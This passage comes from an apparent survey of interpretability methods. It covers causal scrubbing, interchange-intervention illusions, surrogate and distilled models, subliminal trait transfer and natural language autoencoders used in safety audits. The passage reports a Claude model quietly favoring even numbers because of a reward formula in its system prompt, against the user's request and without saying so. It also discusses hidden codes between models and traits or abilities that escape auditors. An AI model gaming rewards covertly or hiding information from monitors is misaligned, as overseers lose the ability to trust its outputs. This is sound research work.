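When people say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would work equally well without it. Redwood Research therefore uses random activations instead of zeros or averages. A random activation has the component's usual range of values but no connection to the current input.

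The method exposed gaps in explanations that had looked reasonable. Redwood Research used it to test three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They measured how much of the model's performance the claims preserved, on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. The first and second claims together preserved 88%, the first and third preserved 84%, and all three preserved 72%. The score was lowest for all three because a more specific explanation permits more swaps, which give it more chances to fail.

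They also studied induction in a two-layer language model, which is when the model continues a repeated sequence, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". The standard account of how attention heads do this preserved only 35%. Adding more routes for information, such as letting a head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

Nobody knows how high the percentage should be. In a comment some months later, one of the researchers said they were unsure what the numbers meant. According to another comment, Buck Shlegeris came to believe that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. The team gave up interpretability research partly because of these results. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on tiny models,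 where an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up.

A false explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. If x equals y in every test input, the method can't distinguish x + y from 2x. Like a circuit, an explanation may even score better when it leaves out a mechanism that normally works against the right answer. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the result most.

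### A map that does the computing

An interchange intervention needs a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they hypothesize that networks store features along linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly mapped to any network that solves the task.

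The theorem requires the possible inputs to be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations and, for each possible output, must have some activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

Roughly, the theorem works because the activation still contains the whole input. Suppose a network adds y and z first, and someone claims that it starts with x + y. A complex enough map can recover all three numbers from the activation, compute x + y, and use the result as a coordinate to swap. After a swap from (4, 6, 9) into (1, 2, 3), the coordinates can form a combination that no real input produces. The map can turn this combination into any activation that makes the network answer 13, which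 is 4 + 6 + 3. The false claim then gets perfect accuracy because the map itself does the addition.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. The algorithm reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A model with 410 million parameters became able to do the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map fit the algorithm almost perfectly at every step they checked.

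One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the same experiment, the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance during training, as a test of the model should. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have been learning part of it themselves. A linear map can also miss features that a network stores non-linearly, and other researchers have found evidence of such features.

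Testing on new inputs also helps if they differ enough from the training inputs. The maps did well on new prompts containing familiar names, even with random models. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This suggests that the map had memorized facts about particular names, which is a reason to design held-out swaps around whatever the map could have memorized.

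### Many explanations pass the same tests

Even simple maps can leave many candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

They first tried every circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They then started from algorithms instead, testing only two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. They found 159 places in the network where one or the other fit with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and each algorithm fit in at least one of those places.

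As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of candidates, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but the reduction leveled off after four gates.

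These totals probably exaggerate the variety, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few distinct swaps that could rule out a circuit, while a language model has vastly more. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were again only three neurons wide. They accept that large models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

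### Changing the output through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified another way a swap can mislead, even when the map is linear. Their toy network copies a number x. Its hidden activation is h = (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so x reaches the output only through h₃.

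Suppose x = 1 in a base run and x = 5 in a source run, and we swap only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced x. Swapping h₁ alone does nothing, because the output doesn't depend on it, and swapping h₂ alone does nothing, because it is the same in both runs. The combined swap works because the difference in h₁ determines how much h₂ changes, which activates a pathway that the network never normally uses. Someone who saw only the output of the combined swap would miss this and conclude that the network stores x along that direction.

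Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They found a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although according to earlier work this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also showed that these swaps are nearly equivalent to a popular method of editing facts in a model's weights. This could explain why such edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

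Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Makelov's check removes the part of the direction that the next layer ignores, then swaps activations along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, the direction is suspect. Wu and colleagues applied the check to (0, 0, 1), the direction the toy network uses. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction kept 20% of its effect and failed the check.

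By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the check ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 before swapping doesn't help, because both directions then keep their full effect. The toy network therefore supports Wu's criticism of the check, but the misleading direction still gives a wrong account of how x normally reaches the output.

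Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. In the MLP layers, Makelov's directions produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of swaps, while the model gets 91.6% of prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swap shifted the logits. The low accuracy weakens this example, but the algebra shows that the effect is possible wherever an ignored direction varies with the input and an inactive direction can affect the output.

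Makelov and colleagues don't reject swaps of this kind, but they ask for evidence about the normal pathway as well as a change in the output. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the positions of the names, and they accepted it only after further experiments confirmed its role in the circuit.

### Circuits small enough to check by hand

Another approach is to train networks that allow fewer rival explanations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

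One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Its full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes one value that marks an opening quote and another that records its type. A later attention head uses the first value to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it sets the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to inspect them all. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

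Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, which led to the prediction that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the whole model close too few brackets. The intact model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is strong evidence, because no ablation or learned map could have produced the error.

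Even so, the main test of these circuits was mean ablation. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, and its performance collapsed when they ablated the circuit itself. Causal scrubbing is stricter, because it requires that any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing be interchangeable, and that every supposedly irrelevant node be replaceable with its value on a random input. The circuits met the first requirement only on some tasks. The second alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, probably because random values reintroduce small influences that a constant average removes.

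Gao and colleagues defend the weaker test by arguing that unnatural average values should usually hurt a bad circuit rather than help it. They also found it better than swapping activations between paired prompts, which gave higher scores but produced circuits that lacked necessary parts. For example, in one task the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping between them never tests the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues concede, however, that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

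Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations, but this again raises the question of how much the translations themselves contribute to the results.

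### What the swaps add

Interventions can distinguish explanations that agree on every ordinary input, such as B and C in the three-number network. A swap can also show that a well-reconstructed part of the activation has no effect. Neither explained variance nor KL divergence on unaltered runs can do this.

But researchers usually still judge a swap by the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing both test whether an explanation matches the network's behavior after its activations are altered. Their results depend on which alterations researchers try, which inputs supply the swapped-in activations, and how researchers map activations to the explanation's variables. A researcher who assumes this map is linear can learn a lot from a swap, but the swap doesn't establish that the assumption was right.

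Some researchers accept several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each network has a unique underlying explanation. The experiments are compatible with both positions, since a unique explanation could exist even if these tests can't identify it. The pragmatic view is safest when the explanations make the same predictions for everything their users will do with them. The two formulations of mechanics are provably equivalent, but two circuits that pass the same finite set of swaps may predict different results for the next one.

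## What can a simpler model trained on a network's outputs reveal?

The explanations discussed so far all use something from inside the network, such as an activation, a layer or a set of weights. Researchers can instead train a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the network using only its inputs and outputs. They then read this surrogate model as an explanation of the network. This is the purest form of the behavioral standard, because no part of the surrogate has to correspond to anything in the network. A surrogate for the three-number network would learn that the output is v, which fits explanations B and C equally well, though only B computes the output the way the network does.

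Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The original model is the teacher and the imitator is the student.

### Trees extracted from networks

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented Trepan, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. A decision tree puts an input through a series of questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of data as the tree grows, because every question divides up the remaining examples. Trepan makes up new inputs and has the network classify them:

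1. Label the training examples with the network's answers instead of the true ones.
2. Choose the leaf where (share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (share of those on which tree and network disagree) is largest.
3. Generate extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 examples there. Find the question that best separates the network's answers, which can take the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?"
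4. Repeat until each leaf contains almost only one answer or the tree has 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik measured success by the agreement rate, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer. The table compares Trepan's trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's accuracy | Agreement of Trepan tree with network |
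|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, so the networks' answers were better teaching material than the true labels.

Two models can agree often just because both are usually right. On the promoter task, which has two possible answers, two models with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 80.5% of the time, so Trepan's 85.7% is only slightly better. On heart disease the same calculation gives 72%, so Trepan's 94.1% is much stronger evidence that the tree learned behavior specific to the network. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) recommend checking this directly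 by training a second student on an unrelated teacher and measuring how often it agrees with the first teacher. In their image experiments, the agreement rate for these unrelated students was often nearly as high as for the first teacher's own student.

Surrogates have become more accurate since Trepan, but not necessarily shorter. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of 32 clinical models using only queries. The fit was worst for neural networks, but the surrogates still explained about 92% of the variation in the networks' outputs. The average error for these networks was 0.269 in log-odds, enough to change a risk of 50% to 57%. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, too many for most people to hold in mind.

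### Explaining one prediction at a time

A simple model may be unable to imitate a complicated one everywhere but able to do so for inputs close to a particular case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a separate surrogate around each prediction. For a text x, it deletes random words to make altered versions z, runs the original model f on each, and looks for the simple model g that minimizes

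Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to x, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, usually by limiting the number of words g can use. In most applications g is linear, so the explanation is a short list of words, each with a coefficient.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive, and we want to explain its answer for "not good". Each deleted word halves the weight π:

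| Version | Weight π | Classifier | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "good" | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| (empty) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The best linear fit starts at 0.75, subtracts 0.65 if "not" is present and adds 0.05 if "good" is present. It explains about 90% of the weighted variation and correctly identifies "not" as the main reason for the low score. But it counts "good" as slight evidence for a positive review, even though deleting "good" from this review raises the classifier's score from 0.10 to 0.20. A sum of separate word weights can't represent this because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

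LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Anyone could check these counts in the data, so the discovery didn't depend on trusting the surrogate.

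Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will fit if the original is highly nonlinear even close to the input being explained. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fit of linear LIME drops sharply as the network becomes more complex. A developer can also deliberately build a model that behaves badly on real inputs but whose local surrogate looks harmless.

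### Auditing a score without access to the model

Auditors often can't query a model and have only a file of past cases with its scores. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) designed *Distill-and-Compare* for this situation. They train one transparent model to imitate the scores and another of the same type to predict what actually happened, such as whether a person was arrested again. Both models add up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. The auditor can therefore subtract one model's curve for age from the other's to see where age's relationship to the scores differs from its relationship to the outcomes.

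The method worked well on scores whose inputs were known. One published score for weapon possession in police stops gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The imitating model recovered these weights exactly and gave zero to everything else. Chicago's police had released 16 features and said their risk score used eight of them. The imitating model gave no importance to the other eight, including race and sex, although several would have helped predict the outcomes.

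The results for COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, were harder to interpret. The imitating model assigned higher risk to African Americans, and lower risk to white people, than the outcomes seemed to warrant. But its estimates of the score were typically off by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest, which is a more flexible model, did no better. Adding about 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98.

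Tan and colleagues tested their suspicion that COMPAS used information missing from their data. If a missing feature affects both the scores and the outcomes, the two transparent models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied.

For this reason, the race result is evidence of a disparity in the scores, which is often what an auditor wants to know, but not evidence that COMPAS takes race as an input. Tan and colleagues included race on purpose, because a model that never receives race can still produce biased scores through features that correlate with it.

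### Is an imperfect surrogate an explanation?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses COMPAS to argue against surrogates in general. ProPublica had fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A surrogate could then predict the scores well by using race, even though COMPAS does not use it.

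Rudin also argues that every surrogate must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original model perfectly would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't be sure whether it is right in their case. Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" and, for important decisions, replace the black box with a model people can read. For example, a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

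A surrogate can be a different model from the original and still match it on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that converts any ensemble of decision trees into a single tree with the same output for every input, though that tree may be too large to read. Someone who has both models' outputs for a particular case can also check whether the surrogate agrees with the original there.

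Rudin's point about features survives both replies, because a surrogate can agree on every case for the wrong reason.

Defenders of surrogates can answer that some uses require only predictions within a stated range. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME fits near the chosen input, and suggest showing users an estimate of how well it fits. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the neighborhood was defined and what share of test cases fit acceptably, and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. *ReasonX* (2026) reports the agreement rate at each leaf of a surrogate tree. This defense works well for a bank that wants to forecast how many applications its model will reject next month, but poorly for an applicant who wants to know why the model rejected theirs.

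### A good match on familiar inputs

A stated range is useful only if people know when they have left it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens outside such a range. They simplified part of the internal computation in copies of small transformers, rather than training new models on the transformers' outputs, but they still judged each copy by whether it made the same predictions as the original.

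Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict which type of bracket closes next in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then simplified the model by compressing the vectors that determine which earlier positions the second layer attends to. When they kept only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

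Another simplification, forcing the model to attend only to its top-scoring position, had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so a safety case based on it would be a little too optimistic.

They found similar gaps in transformers trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for programming languages the model had not seen. But they found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

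One likely cause is that the compression keeps the directions with the most variance. In the bracket model, these directions encoded coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which were usually enough for familiar patterns. In a simpler example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two dimensions of its activations preserved the easy feature perfectly, but performance on the hard one fell to chance. Surrogates trained on outputs have a similar weakness for a different reason. Their training does little to teach them anything that rarely changes the output in the training data.

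### Students with capacity to spare

A surrogate can match a network poorly even when it isn't too simple to copy it. Stanton and colleagues gave the surrogate, or student, the same architecture as its teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. For a 56-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added many synthetic pictures to the student's training data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

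The students often failed to match their teachers even on the pictures they trained on. Agreement on these pictures was only about 60% when they were altered most heavily. In a 20-layer version, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement from 79% to 83%.

Stanton and colleagues traced the problem to optimization. They started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the trained student disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 37.5%, they agreed nearly 100% of the time. A matching student therefore existed, but ordinary training from a random start didn't find it.

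*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%. Engineers seldom mind, since a student can perform well without copying its teacher. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship between how often students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed. Imperfect agreement is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the student to explain the teacher. A student's accuracy is weak evidence that it behaves like the teacher, and a low agreement rate may be due to the training procedure rather than any complexity in the teacher.

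### Abilities that the student leaves behind

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can match its teacher's outputs almost perfectly and still lack something the teacher has. Unlearning means training a model to lose an unwanted ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Existing methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

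Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on English only. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other started from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero, so neither student's outputs showed any ability in Korean.

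The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started out bilingual learned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened in arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division. Two models can therefore have almost the same outputs while only one retains a suppressed ability.

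They then used this as a safety technique. They applied standard unlearning methods to a model and distilled the result into a student with random weights, which made the unwanted ability much harder to bring back. The benefit was smaller in one arithmetic case, where unlearning had produced a poor teacher. That teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method. They also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher instead of random weights. The more they damaged it, the more slowly the ability came back, which suggests that the ability survives in the weights and doesn't pass through the outputs.

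Distillation is good at removing suppressed abilities, so it is a poor way to look for them. If an investigator distilled a suspicious model into a fresh student and studied the student, it would lack the suppressed ability, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the original lacked it too.

### Traits that the student picks up

The opposite can also happen. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from outputs that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

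1. Instruct a teacher to love a particular animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

With the model's standard system prompt (a short text placed before every conversation) and wolves as the animal, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

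Cloud's explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and these starting weights. On any set of inputs, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The dot product of this change with δ is a positive multiple of ‖Jδ‖², so it can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even if the inputs are only lists of numbers. This shows how a trait could transfer, but doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will.

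In later experiments, a shared initialization helped but was not always necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students from the small Pythia-160M models on number lists and counted those that gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and saw their original training data in different orders, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When students instead learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, coming from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

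Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of adding a small low-rank correction (LoRA), and they consider it a fragile artifact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. The effect also depends on the prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when Nief and colleagues removed the standard system prompt it had seen in training. When they trained and tested students with a prompt telling the model that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

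The trait leaves a trace in the outputs that a reader would not notice. Tang and colleagues generated random lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5–36% in larger OLMo models. This trace may be the main difference from the unlearning experiments. A preference slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers the student trains on, whereas successful unlearning removes nearly all signs of the ability from the outputs.

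A student can therefore reveal something about its teacher that nobody would find by reading the training data or by comparing the two models on more number lists. To find it, an investigator would have to ask the right question with the right prompt, or look inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) takes the second approach, identifying acquired traits from the change in the student's weights without seeing the training data. It also points out that most earlier experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference for something from one that has only acquired the concept of it. So if a student keeps mentioning wolves, that is only weak evidence that its teacher likes them.

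### Matching internal layers as well

Since outputs alone leave so much undetermined, an obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher's activations too. *FitNets* (2014) did this to compress image classifiers. During training, an intermediate layer of the student also had to predict the activations of an intermediate layer of the teacher. The students had more layers than their teachers, but the layers were narrower and the students had far fewer parameters. *FitNets* reports that the students matched or outperformed their teachers on several image benchmarks.

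Requiring a student to match its teacher's activations as well as its outputs rules out some students that reach the right answer from unrelated activations. But the requirement applies to a chosen layer, and a student with more layers than its teacher can't be following the same steps layer by layer. Matching activations doesn't ensure matching outputs either. Stanton and colleagues started some students from the weights their teacher had before training. This made the students' activations slightly more similar to the teacher's, but their rate of agreement with the teacher was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for students with random starting weights.

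Later work tries to match the teacher's mechanism. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) reports that students trained on outputs reorganize, compress and discard components that their teachers use. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) therefore picks out the teacher's circuit for a task and trains corresponding components of the student to behave like it. These students did better than students trained on outputs alone. That is a good reason to use the method for training, but the student is only as good an explanation as the circuit the researchers chose to copy, and the uncertainties about circuits described earlier still apply.

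A student trained this way is still a neural network. Unless it is much easier to read than its teacher, as a transcoder is meant to be for a single layer, researchers have two networks to explain instead of one. It could still be useful when they can't inspect the teacher's internals, for example when an open model stands in for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined such pairs and found that the two models can give different importance to the same parts of the input even when their predictions or mechanisms are similar. It recommends testing a stand-in on the kind of claim researchers want to make with it.

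## Are written explanations true if they let the activation be rebuilt?

A student network can be as hard to read as its teacher, and the directions in a feature dictionary mean nothing to a person until someone labels them. A plain English description avoids both problems. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a pair of language models, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), to produce such descriptions. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Anthropic already uses NLAs in safety audits, where a false description could mislead investigators.

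### From activation to words and back

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which is the model under study. A language model normally turns each token into a vector, its embedding, before the first layer. The verbalizer is prompted to describe a vector, with the activation replacing one token's embedding in the prompt, and it writes a few short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It takes the passages as input, and a learned matrix and offset convert its last activation into ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.

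Training tries to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the activation scaled to length 1. Most SAEs use the same squared error, but an NLA has a passage of English in place of the sparse code.

Plain copies of the target model can't do this. The verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation as an embedding, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and summarizes what a language model would probably be attending to when it reaches the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This usually gives an explained variance of 0.3–0.4. Claude never sees the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text.

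The verbalizer then trains with reinforcement learning. It samples descriptions and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty on the verbalizer's KL divergence from its warm-started version discourages large changes in its writing. Explained variance rises to 0.6–0.8.

### What the objective leaves out

The squared error compares the rebuilt activation with the original. It doesn't check the description against the text or the model's computation, so any string of words can score well if the reconstructor can decode it. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while explained variance went up. The warm start and the KL penalty keep the English readable. A verbalizer could also score well by copying the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some verbatim quotation,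 but the explanations are too short to reproduce a long context.

Squared error also gives little weight to small components of the activation here, as it does in SAEs. Scaling the three-number network's activation to length 1 leaves little besides the sign of u, so a verbalizer could score well by reporting that sign without mentioning v.

### Anthropic's checks

Since truth isn't part of the objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for it separately. They chose cases where they could predict what an activation would contain and checked whether the explanations mentioned it. Scores on five such tests improved during training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

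They also tested whether the verbalizer was passing information to the reconstructor through a private code hidden in the wording. Rewriting the explanation should destroy such a code, but paraphrasing it, translating it into French or shuffling its passages lowered explained variance only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The explanations also agreed well with the SAE features active on the same text, though this is a loose test because the NLA's claims are often more specific than the features.

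The results for individual claims were worse. NLAs confabulate, which means they make fluent, specific claims that are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation may name a source the text never mentions. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims were more often right when they were about a text's theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at several neighboring tokens rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading NLAs for repeated themes.

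Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, which suggests that reconstruction has some connection to truth. But the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

### Steering with edited explanations

If an explanation describes something the model uses, editing the explanation should make it possible to change the model's behavior in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then took three steps:

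1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation.
2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction Δ.
3. They added Δ to the model's activation at the line break, scaled to a fraction α of the activation's length.

With α at 0.5 or above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

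Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" even if it had been planning something else. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token in the system prompt and steered with the difference. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. However, the original behavior depended on the size of the reward and on sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

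Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited words matter but draw a weaker conclusion. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that penalized even numbers. The experiment shows that a state at that token influences the answer, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers. Steering also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer, because the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a useful direction even if much of the original explanation was false.

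### Which claims does the reconstruction need?

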